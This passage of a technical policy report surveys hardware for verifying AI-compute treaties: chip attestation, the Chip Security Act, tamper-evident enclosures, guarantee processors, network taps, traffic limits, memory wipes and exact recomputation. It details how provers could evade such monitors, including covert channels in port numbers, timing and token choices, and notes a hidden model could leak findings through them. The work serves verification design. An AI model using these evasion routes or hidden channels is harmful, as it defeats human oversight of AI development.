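| Google | None on its TPU chips, although the newest has secure boot. Google's cloud also rents out protected NVIDIA GPUs |
| Amazon | No equivalent on Trainium or Inferentia. Amazon attests the software on the server around them |

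The survey of accelerators does not cover Intel. In these systems, Intel mainly supplies the protected virtual machine on the processor, which NVIDIA's scheme needs from either Intel or AMD. It is unclear whether any Intel accelerator offers comparable protection. AMD's *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* (2025) describes Instinct accelerators as "advancing" confidential computing but doesn't name a product that supports it.

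These gaps matter because the leading developers use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. A rule that required GPU attestation would cover only part of its work, and a developer could avoid the rule by moving work to chips without the feature.

Customer demand can influence whether chipmakers develop protected hardware. According to elsiejang1, NVIDIA began researching protected GPUs because a single customer asked for them, and a Google representative said that more demand might lead Google to add the feature to its TPU roadmap. A government could create that demand by law.

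### The Chip Security Act as a source of demand

The Chip Security Act is the US bill most likely to require governance functions on chips. Under it, advanced chips would need some means of location verification before export. Eight members of the House introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to Legis1.

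The committee's version of the Chip Security Act is weaker than the original. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gives the Commerce Department up to a year to act, while the original bill gave it 180 days. Commerce could also choose among inspections, statements by companies, and ping-based checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If it chose inspections, the Act would create no demand for chip features. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and that an operator who knows the date can move things beforehand.

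One part of the Senate bill may matter more for treaties. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, Commerce would have a year to study further mechanisms, including tamper prevention and workload verification, and could then require them within two years of finishing the study. If the bill passed at the end of 2026, those requirements might not take effect until the end of 2029.

The chip industry has resisted the bill's tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision later that month to require Fleet Intelligence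 is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible, though it doesn't show that the tracking would withstand an attack.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that a location feature could give hackers a new way into the chip. The risk seems modest for software that has public code and only reads data, and more serious for new circuits or firmware that accept outside commands. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would let the government approve more exports because officials could see where the chips went.

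The Act's sponsors hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. In July 2026, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version was expected to include it. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a draft on 8 December. It is too early for a developer to budget for customers that only the Act would create.

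### Attackers who can open the server

Researchers have defeated attestation with physical attacks. They opened servers, attached equipment and broke the protections on the processors, in some cases obtaining the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report that passes every check. Companies can fix some flaws with new firmware, but updates do little against someone who can read signals directly from the hardware.

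Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package and probe the connections inside. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights called for trusted execution environments (TEEs) with physical protection at its second-highest security level, and found that GPUs didn't have that protection.

This weakness is tolerable for export enforcement. Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler may have to attack chips one at a time, which would be expensive for thousands of chips. An official who keeps a list of individual chips can also notice when two machines report the same identity.

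A state is better placed to falsify reports, because it can afford to ruin many chips while learning how and needs to falsify reports only for the machines it wants to misuse. An inspector from a rival state could reasonably treat a failed report as grounds for a visit. A passing report would be weak evidence unless the server sat in an enclosure that showed whether anyone had opened it.

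## Building tamper-resistant enclosures and added security processors

An operator who can open a server may be able to defeat its protections without leaving a trace, as KU Leuven (2025) found with protected Intel and AMD machines. The flexHEG design tries to prevent this by adding a guarantee processor that outsiders can inspect to an AI chip, and an enclosure that protects both the chip and the processor from tampering.

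### The guarantee processor and the interlock

When the AI chip's work complies with the agreed rules, the guarantee processor signs a certificate, which the chip's owner can choose whether to share. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and going by the majority result. A back door in one processor then could not approve a forbidden job on its own, though each extra supplier is another company that could attempt sabotage.

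An attacker could feed false readings to a processor that only observes the AI chip, so Petrie and Aarne prefer an interlock like the one in the 2024 funding call, which everything sent to the chip must pass through. The interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. The guarantee processor decides which other chips receive the key, so it can identify which chips are working together and keep its own chip out of a cluster that is too large. But each sender uses the same key for all its recipients, so an attacker who broke into one device could read or forge messages from every sender whose key that device held.

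An interlock closer to the chip has access to more of the work but must handle much more data. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption on an H100:

| Position of the interlock | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |
| On NVLink, the fast connection between nearby chips | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| On the slower route to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |

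Their rough guess is that operators would ordinarily tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent, rising to 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with high-level political support. By that standard, only the slowest route is cheap enough for voluntary use, unless dedicated encryption circuits lower the cost of the others.

That slower route runs through the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Modern cards already have programmable processors and encryption hardware, and a data centre can replace them without changing the AI chips. For instance, Amazon uses its own cards in NVIDIA's racks. Petrie and Aarne consider the card the most promising place for an outside developer to start.

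However, the 72 chips in an NVIDIA NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card, so a job that fits in one rack could run largely unobserved. The card could also read the chips' memory directly, but an attacker might falsify the readings, and NVIDIA's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from doing this when Petrie and Aarne were writing.

### Counting operations across several chips

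A treaty might limit the number of operations that may go into a model. A simple running total would count some operations twice, because chips in a cluster pass results back and forth. For example, chip A might perform 2,000 operations and send the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A then adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000.

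Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each interlock to keep a list with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. With three chips, it works like this:

1. The operator switches the chips off to clear their memory. Each interlock then creates a new identifier and sets its count to zero.
2. A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, along with the list "A: 2,000".
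3. B performs 1,000 operations and sends its result to A and C with the list "A: 2,000, B: 1,000".
4. A has meanwhile performed another 500. It keeps its own, higher entry of 2,500, adds B's entry, and sends C the list "A: 2,500, B: 1,000".
5. C has done no work yet. Adding the totals of the two lists it received would give 6,500. It instead keeps the highest entry for each chip, which gives the correct total of 3,500.

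The list needs about 30 bytes per chip, or 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange. More complicated rules might need a full record of which operation produced which data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, this record would grow by a gigabyte every second, too fast for each device to store its own copy.

A developer could try to evade the count by saving a half-trained model, restarting the cluster, and loading the model as if it were fresh data. An auditor could inspect incoming data and vouch for its hash, or the interlocks could hold unexplained data back for a time. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs and nine waits, or 27 months of waiting alone. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30.)

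The method misses work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning examples. It could therefore miss a large share of the work in training methods that produce many attempts and keep only a few. It also needs an accurate count from each chip, which would come from performance counters, the chip's instructions or its power use. A prover might try to falsify any of these.

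### Who can change the rules

A guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the agreed parties have signed them. If three of five parties had to sign, no government could change the rules alone. But an update can also change the list of signatories, so three parties could exclude the other two unless changing the list required more signatures.

Owners might also ignore an update. This doesn't matter if the device only issues certificates, because each certificate identifies the rules it refers to. To enforce new rules, the parties could use expiring licences, as in CNAS's design, with each licence specifying the oldest acceptable version. With three-month licences, an owner could delay an update by up to three months.

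Owners may worry that the rules will keep getting stricter. One safeguard is a permanent minimum set of rules, such as a cap on cluster size, that owners can always return to. But if someone finds a security flaw in that version, nobody can fix it without the owners' cooperation.

### How an enclosure detects a break-in

In the most established method, engineers embed a fine, winding conductor in the enclosure's walls and continuously measure its resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts or displaces the conductor changes the reading. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone unplugs the machine. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and rapid temperature changes.

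An enclosure can also have a physical fingerprint, or physically unclonable function. The device derives a secret key from small, random differences in the walls' electrical properties, and damage to the walls changes those properties so that the device can no longer reproduce the key. This needs no battery. But producing the key may take seconds, while some attacks call for a response within milliseconds, so adding active sensors would help. An attacker with fine probes might also read the key while the chip is using it. Placing the circuits where nobody can reach them without destroying the fingerprint would help prevent this.

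Radio sensors measure how waves travel inside the enclosure, which changes when a tool enters. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) points out that the original design assumed an attacker could not predict the effect of tampering, but a determined attacker might build a replica to practise on. It proposes adding a surface with adjustable reflections. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of an earlier prototype used only metal probes.

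Chipmakers are starting to build sensors into chips. In November 2026 AMD introduced versions of its Versal chips with a sensor layer bonded to the back (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). The chip will not start if someone has damaged or removed the layer. Versal chips are reprogrammable processors rather than data-centre AI accelerators, so one might serve as a guarantee processor, though a rival government would still have to trust AMD's design.

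### What to do after an alarm

The basic response to tampering is to erase the device's secret keys, so that it can no longer sign certificates or decrypt protected data. The verifier also needs to know that tampering has occurred, so each device could regularly signal that all is well, and inspectors would investigate any device that stopped signaling.

Some designs would also destroy the AI chip. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues included permanent disablement in the standard response to tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes it optional. The change is sensible because evidence of tampering is enough for a verifier that only needs to detect cheating. Disablement is necessary when the restrictions on the chip must hold even if its owner openly abandons the treaty.

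False alarms would also be expensive. If each chip averaged one false alarm per century, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Replacing them would cost about $30 million at $30,000 each, the price implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s.

Petrie and Aarne suggest destroying a chip with a surge from charged capacitors, which engineers could add to existing hardware, or with tiny fuse-like elements that the chipmaker would have to build in. A hardware developer funded partly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund tested a cruder method, small commercial explosives, on older NVIDIA GPUs. According to BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), four of the eight tests destroyed the chip, one only knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The developer called the method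 suitable for immediate deployment but had not yet built or certified a safe container for it, and few data-centre operators would want explosives in their servers even with such a container.

### Chip, board, tray or rack

A larger enclosure is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but it contains more parts that can fail. Ideally nobody would open it once it is sealed, since someone could tamper with the hardware while pretending to repair it.

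Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how often repairs might be necessary. Petrie and Aarne cite 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, with hardware responsible for 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. If all 466 had been unexpected, about 360 would have come from hardware, or 0.15 per chip per year. Applying that rate to the layout of an NVL72 rack gives the following:

| Enclosure | AI chips inside | Average time between hardware interruptions |
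|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 6.5 years |
| Board | 2 | 3.3 years |
| Tray | 4 | 20 months |
| Rack | 72 | 5 weeks |

Technicians would not need to open the enclosure for every fault, because a restart fixes many of them and others are in cables or switches outside it. Operators could also include spare chips and leave broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would work better for the NVL72, whose chips connect through central switches, than for Google's grid of TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

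Cooling is the other main difficulty, because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts. A wall between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure can let air in through metal foam, which blocks any straight path for a probe. With liquid cooling, pipes can pass through the enclosure wall, or the coolant can stay inside and transfer its heat at the wall.

For a small company, a tray is probably the best place to start. Trays come in standard sizes, the company wouldn't need to change the chip, and a successful break-in would expose four chips instead of 72.

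### What the teams have made

TamperSec, a for-profit startup founded by Jonathan Happel, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. It has advertised for engineers in London and San Francisco to design sensor layers and networks of conductive traces, and to write software that precisely measures their electrical properties. It offers employees stock options, and its *Cofounder* advertisement offered a second founder an equal share. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026), the Oxford paper that proposes a gateway for data-centre traffic, cites only the company's website for TamperSec's work. TamperSec has published no prototype measurements or results of an independent attack, so there is no public evidence that its enclosures have passed the design stage.

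Even less is known about the other companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Earendil as a limited liability company with two projects, on security layers and standards infrastructure, but it is unclear who runs them or what they have produced. Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant records, lists the recipient of Saturn Data's 2024 grant as Saturn Data Inc. There is no public evidence of a flexHEG prototype from either company. They may be working privately, which would be normal for a security company, but a donor considering a second grant should ask for a demonstration.

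A team in the network around the software company Protocol Labs is designing open, tamper-proof hardware that would disable itself if someone broke the rules. The team says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and other events, and has raised philanthropic seed funding. The team's membership and legal form are unclear, as is how well the prototypes worked. This evidence is slightly better than the evidence for the three companies, but a demonstration without measurements isn't enough to place the hardware at the laboratory prototype stage of the five-stage scale.

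Petrie, Aarne and colleagues also described work in 2024 on an open-source proof of concept, made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. It was meant as a starting point for other researchers, not as a secure device. By April 2025 there was a flexHEG prototype that measured power use in fine detail, though it is unclear whether this was the same device.

As of late 2026, no team has publicly shown a working guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In Petrie and Aarne's development plan, the finished system needs the enclosure and processor to record the chips' work and run the automatic checks, but researchers can start developing both functions with an ordinary programmable network card or just software. If the full record proves too difficult, the enclosed processor could still run simpler programs that recognise types of work.

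### A startup or a non-profit?

The case for a startup is that AI companies may pay for enclosures to protect their models from theft. *AI Chip Enclosures*, an unsigned plan to wrap AI chips in a layer with a physical fingerprint, gives the large potential market as the reason for choosing a for-profit company. One sign of demand is that *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI accelerators that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance for this purpose, so in a publicly minded programme they would give it lower priority than simply making tampering evident.

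Companies have sold similar products before. CircuitNet describes a tamper-responding package that IBM and the materials company Gore developed for a cryptographic processor. Private Machines sells a whole server that, according to HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, keeps its data safe even from people with physical access. CyberSecTools' *Private Machines ENFORCER* traces the technology to work for the US defence and homeland security departments. Revenue from such customers could pay for repairs and updates long after a grant runs out, and stock options help a startup compete for engineers.

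Security customers would normally expect to control the keys and open the enclosure for repairs, but a treaty verifier could not let the owner do either. Another problem is that IBM and Private Machines publish little about how their protection works. A startup's best customers might also be American defence agencies, which would be unlikely to make its product more acceptable in China.

A non-profit could publish its designs and work on the parts that nobody will buy. One option is a focused research organisation, a temporary non-profit with a full-time team and a single technical goal. It would suit the guarantee processor and the record of computation, which would each result in a design that many manufacturers could use. Its main weakness is that it depends on donors.

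The work is probably best divided between a company, which could build the enclosure, and a focused research organisation, which could develop the guarantee processor and its software. Donors who fund the company should require it to publish the enclosure's design and to offer a version in which the verifier must approve every opening. If the company refuses because its security customers object, the donors will know early that the commercial product isn't suitable for a treaty.

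## Building monitors outside the chip

A treaty could come before guarantee processors or enclosures are ready for mass production. MIRI's technical governance team, the engineering firm Amodo, and a group of authors with Oxford ties have therefore turned to equipment that technicians could add to existing data centres.

Cankaya wants a system that could be in place within weeks or months, uses parts already in production, and costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. Amodo wants its memory-wiping method to work even if the verifier distrusts all of the prover's hardware.

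The groups are not fully independent of each other. Naci Cankaya wrote MIRI's system design and a research note on network taps, and is first author of the Oxford paper on a gateway for data-centre traffic.

### One request through MIRI's design

Cankaya published the system design in June 2026 and invited readers to find mistakes in it. Suppose someone asks an American chatbot for help with a computer program, under a treaty that lets China check the data centre. The request would go through the system like this:

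1. The request enters an isolated group of servers through a cable with a tap on it, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap handles both as part of one long stream of bytes, along with file transfers, administrators' commands and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap hashes the stream in batches and sends only the hashes to the verifier. It doesn't add the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Each side notes the time when a hash arrives.
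3. The prover keeps the original data and calculates the same hashes, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It also writes a manifest, a list of what each range of hashes contains.
4. Some time later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and one of them covers part of the chatbot's answer. The verifier sends this choice over a one-way link to a sealed evaluation environment inside the prover's data centre.
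5. The prover gives the environment the matching data and the details needed to repeat the work.
6. At least three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hash and run the request again. They then check whether the model was an approved one and whether the request was for a forbidden purpose.
7. If the clusters agree, the environment releases a minimal verdict. If they disagree, it releases nothing and the parties investigate.

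The environment resembles the information barriers of nuclear arms control, which measure something secret and release only an agreed answer. Even a blocked verdict can leak information, because the verifier's cluster could be rigged to give a wrong result as a signal. Each such fault reveals one bit, so the parties would agree on how many to tolerate.

Rerunning a large model takes a fast AI chip, which the verifier may not trust either. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple computer in charge of that chip. The small computer gives the chip the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip can't just repeat the answer and has to do the calculation to match it.

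Checking old records also makes evasion harder to plan. The verifier can recheck last year's hashes with better software, so a cheater has to evade detection by software that doesn't exist yet. This works only while the prover has to keep the data.

### How many samples are enough

If a share *p* of the work breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* randomly chosen pieces of it, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 0.1 per cent of the work breaks the rules, that chance is 63 per cent with 1,000 checks, about 95 per cent with 3,000, and almost 100 per cent with 10,000.

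The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre, so a large one needs no more checks than a small one. But at a large data centre, even a low violation rate can mean many violations. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 GPUs answer about 17 billion requests a day, so a rate of 0.1 per cent would be 17 million requests a day. Repeating the audit allows the verifier to detect lower rates. After 30 days with 3,000 checks a day, it would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a steady violation rate of 0.0033 per cent, or about 570,000 requests a day.

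If 0.1 per cent of jobs are forbidden and the software recognises half of the forbidden jobs it checks, 3,000 checks have only a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one. Recognising an unapproved model is straightforward, but recognising a forbidden use of an approved model takes judgement. Cankaya lists the reliability of AI inspectors as an open problem.

Because so few checks are necessary, Cankaya is more optimistic than Baker and colleagues about zero-knowledge proofs, which would remove the need for a sealed environment. In one published test, an A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of the example fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, that would rule out a violation rate above 0.028 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But current proofs do not reproduce the exact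 rounding of an AI chip's arithmetic, and Cankaya treats them as a backup.

### How rival processors check each other

This design depends entirely on the tap, which each side has a reason to sabotage. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and four colleagues describe a Secure Gateway Device in which each side supplies some of the processors and can check the other's.

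The device first has to remove messages hidden in the addressing information around the data. When a computer opens a connection, it picks a port number, which is normally arbitrary. A computer that picks 5000 to mean "no" and 5001 to mean "yes" sends one secret bit per connection. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. A component called an active warden therefore replaces such numbers with random ones.

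If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each side's generator commits to a number and reveals it only after the other has committed. The device then combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the American generator picked 1011 and the Chinese one picked 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because neither knows the other's number when it commits to its own.

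A processor that the verifier trusts then hashes the data. The prover worries that this processor will leak secrets, and the verifier worries that the prover will tamper with the hashes. The device deals with both worries by copying the signal:

- A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of every hash, which the prover compares with its own calculation.
- The hashes then pass through a device that the prover trusts, which sends them on at fixed times. This removes any message hidden in their timing or in the properties of the light.
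- A second splitter returns a copy of the final signal to the verifier's processor, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

The two sides need to agree only on the splitters and similar optical parts. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The processors can come from rival suppliers, and Cankaya recommends this because two devices with the same design might have the same flaw. It is still unclear how a processor that detects a mismatch could raise an alarm that the other side can't block or fake.

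The verifier might also try to guess the data behind a hash. If each hash covered one token, and a model used 200,000 different tokens, the verifier could hash all of them in advance and look up the answer. Hashing 100 packets of data together makes this impractical.

Storage is affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. If 100,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, and each token travelled in its own 200-byte message, they would generate 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to hold a year's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

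A Python simulation of the gateway handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the traffic in the storage example. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because researchers at Rice University have built an active warden for links of 100 gigabits a second. But their warden had a single trusted owner, and the cross-checks between hostile owners have not been tested.

### Taps at the edge and inside

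A gateway at the edge of a data centre covers all traffic in and out. It can expose the results of secret work as they leave, but it does not directly show the work. To see that, the verifier would need to tap the cables between the servers, which carry the numbers that chips exchange during a calculation.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price. Optical taps inside it would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and would probably have to record random samples because there is too much traffic to capture in full. Ordinary taps are a mature product. The German stock exchange, for example, used 60 devices to record its network traffic in Frankfurt.

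Inside the data centre, the difficulty of tapping a cable depends on its type. A splitter on an optical fibre diverts some of the light without delaying the rest. Copper cables, which connect chips over a few metres within a rack, have no equivalent, so a tap has to read the signal electronically and send it on. This adds delay and requires help from the equipment makers. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture a copper tap.

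The splitter in an optical tap leaves less light for the receiver, and at the speeds of AI networks the remaining light may be too weak to read reliably without an amplifier. Amodo has compared tap designs for signal loss, reliability and delay, and in June 2026 it was still investigating whether simple splitters work on the fastest links. If they don't, taps between servers will take longer to deploy and cost more.

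### Limiting traffic between servers

A cheaper approach, on the same principle as RAND's fixed set, is to limit the volume of traffic and ignore its content. After each training step, copies of a model on different servers exchange gradients, which are corrections to the model's weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that gradients are about as large as the model, while serving a user requires sending only the question and the answer.

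Training a large model takes far more bandwidth than serving it to users. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its gradients take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. A server group that sends and receives that amount every ten seconds needs about 270 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. A group of 72 chips serving users, with each chip handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second.

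This calculation comes from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), a project supervised by a member of MIRI's team. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured real traffic on two rented servers with two A100 chips each. The servers trained two language models and, at other times, generated text, images and video.

| Work | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
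| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| Training that exchanges updates every 500 steps | Almost none, with bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

A limit of one megabyte a second distinguished both types of training from everything else except the initial loading of a model. The second type uses a method called DiLoCo to reduce communication. The monitor detected it by its bursts of traffic, which a careful cheater would spread out. The ordinary training run sent more than 10 terabytes between the servers, which would take at least 116 days at that limit. The DiLoCo run sent about 100 gigabytes, which would take 28 hours. The limit would still slow a cheater down, but DiLoCo removes about 99 per cent of the delay.

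The right limit also depends on the equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that a group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 would exceed one megabyte a second even in permitted use. They did not test reinforcement learning, which may need far less communication than the training they measured. In reinforcement learning, a model mostly generates attempts at a task, and updates use much less computing. The limit would not affect training that fits inside one group of chips.

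Their monitor was a program on the prover's own servers, and they call it "trivially spoofable". A separate device would be harder to spoof. Amodo has built a prototype that uses network cards with their own processors to limit the bandwidth of a whole tray. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the prototype a success but give no figures, so it is unclear how tight the limit was or whether anyone tried to get around it.

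Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* calculates that under such limits, covertly training a model with 60 trillion parameters would take at least 350 times as many chips or as much time. Lucid hopes to sell verification technology. Nobody can test the estimate directly, because it concerns a model about ten times the size of today's largest.

### Wiping the memory

A cheater who stays under a traffic limit could still build up the results of secret training in the servers' memory. A memory wipe would remove them. The prover fills the memory with data the verifier can predict, and the verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. If the prover answers correctly and quickly enough, the memory had no room for anything else.

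The verifier could send all this data over the network, but filling a rack, which holds about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours on an ordinary data-centre link. Amodo instead has the prover's machine generate the data from a short starting value. The machine calculates and stores a long series of labels, each a hash of earlier ones. A cheater might keep secret data in the memory and recalculate labels when the verifier asks for them, so the machine may store only labels that take too long to recalculate.

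This requirement makes wiping slow. Amodo's first published results left out part of it, and the corrected calculation for 130 gibibytes (GiB) of memory goes as follows:

- The memory holds about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each.
- To produce them, the machine has to calculate 9.1 trillion labels, about 2,084 for each one it keeps. The rest are intermediate steps.
- At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes a second, this takes about 222,000 seconds, or nearly 62 hours. (Amodo rounds this down to 61.)

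Amodo then made the calculation much faster by splitting it up. It assumed that the verifier expects each answer within a millisecond, in which time a cheater could calculate 40,900 hashes. A label is therefore safe if recalculating it takes more hashes than that, and Amodo chose 65,536, the next power of two. Small webs of labels are enough to reach this number, so the machine can fill the memory with many of them instead of one gigantic web. Each small web supplies 65,536 labels, or two mebibytes of data. By Amodo's scaling rule, using small webs cuts the intermediate steps per label to about a quarter. The processor can also work on many webs at once.

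Amodo tested this version on a server with H200 chips. Scaling the results up to the memory of a GB200 tray gives an estimated wiping time of 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes, but nobody has confirmed this by wiping one.

Disks are much slower. Amodo filled a one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, but writing slowed sharply after about 12 GiB, and the job took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours, and Amodo expects it could take longer. Writing to several drives at once or moving the disks out of the trays might help.

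The smallest and most complete experiment used a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Amodo's program wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. Wiping a data centre is harder because the prover must wipe every connected device at the same time, or a cheater could move the data from one to another. Those devices include the network switches, which have their own memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe them.

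### Getting the same output twice

Recomputation is most useful if the second run gives exactly the same output as the first. On AI chips it often doesn't, because the chips round their results and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Tiny differences like this occasionally change a language model's next word.

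A verifier that tolerates such differences lets the prover encode hidden messages by choosing between words that would both pass the check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.1 bits per token, based on the best published checks. For 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully occupied and the prover controls every answer, but Cankaya and colleagues still consider this channel by far the largest remaining leak through the gateway.

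Exact recomputation would close this gap. Cankaya argues that the rounding is predictable if the prover records five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was divided among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chip processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. The verifier can then rerun the work on the same type of chip or use software that imitates the chip's rounding.

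Cankaya has demonstrated the second method on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using a proof-of-concept program that is not yet efficient. There is also some evidence that commercial developers could accept the need for repeatable results. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes a large production model produce them, reportedly with little loss of speed. It is less clear whether other leading developers could do the same without slowing their services.

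### What exists as hardware

| Part | What exists | What is still on paper or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Taps | Commercial taps, and physical prototypes for AI verification by Amodo and another developer, Ulyssean | Proof that splitters work on the fastest links between servers |
| Secure Gateway Device | A slow software simulation | The device itself |
| Traffic limits | Software tested on four chips, and Amodo's tray-level prototype | Tests on a realistic cluster, and a published attack |
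| Memory wipes | A full demonstration on a Raspberry Pi, and speed tests on H200 hardware | A wipe of a rack or of network switches |
| Exact recomputation | Software for one small model | Efficient software for the largest models |
| Sealed evaluation environment | Similar devices for simpler tasks | The complete environment |
| Defences against hidden radio and power-line signals | Expensive products for rooms that hold secrets | A version cheap enough for a whole data centre |

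On the five-stage scale, the wipes and traffic limits are laboratory prototypes, and the gateway and the evaluation environment are written designs. No one has connected the parts into a working system.

### Scale and hidden channels

*Can Governments Quickly and Cheaply Slow AI Training* argues that verification could slow training substantially only if it met at least one of three thresholds: the prover accounts for more than 95 per cent of its computing, the prover wipes its memory every few minutes, or recomputation reduces the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01 per cent. The essay's author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

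The published experiments don't meet these thresholds either. Amodo estimates that a wipe would take 43 minutes without disks. The gateway paper's figure of 0.1 bits per token is about 0.5% of what a token could carry, which is about 50 times too high if the threshold percentage measures the same thing. Work on accounting for all of a cluster's computing was still unpublished in June 2026. Exact recomputation seems to have the best chance of reaching its threshold, because in principle the prover has no choice of words to exploit.

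Cankaya replies that a verifier doesn't have to close every hidden channel. A covert adversary must evade all the checks every time, and limiting leaks to less than a few kilobits a second is much easier than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

This is a good defense against the theft or secret training of a large model, which requires moving huge files. It is less convincing against secret use of a model already inside the cluster. One kilobit a second carries about 20 words of plain English a second, so a hidden model could report its findings faster than anyone could read them aloud. The gateway paper acknowledges this risk and proposes also checking how much computing the cluster is doing, but that depends on the unfinished accounting work.

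Cankaya and colleagues reply that monitoring a larger data centre mostly takes more of the same equipment. That is plausible for taps at the edge, which work independently of one another, but doubtful for memory wipes, because each extra device is another place to hide data during the wipe. Each extra evaluation environment is also another place from which the prover's secrets could leak, and even a leak of a few bits might matter.

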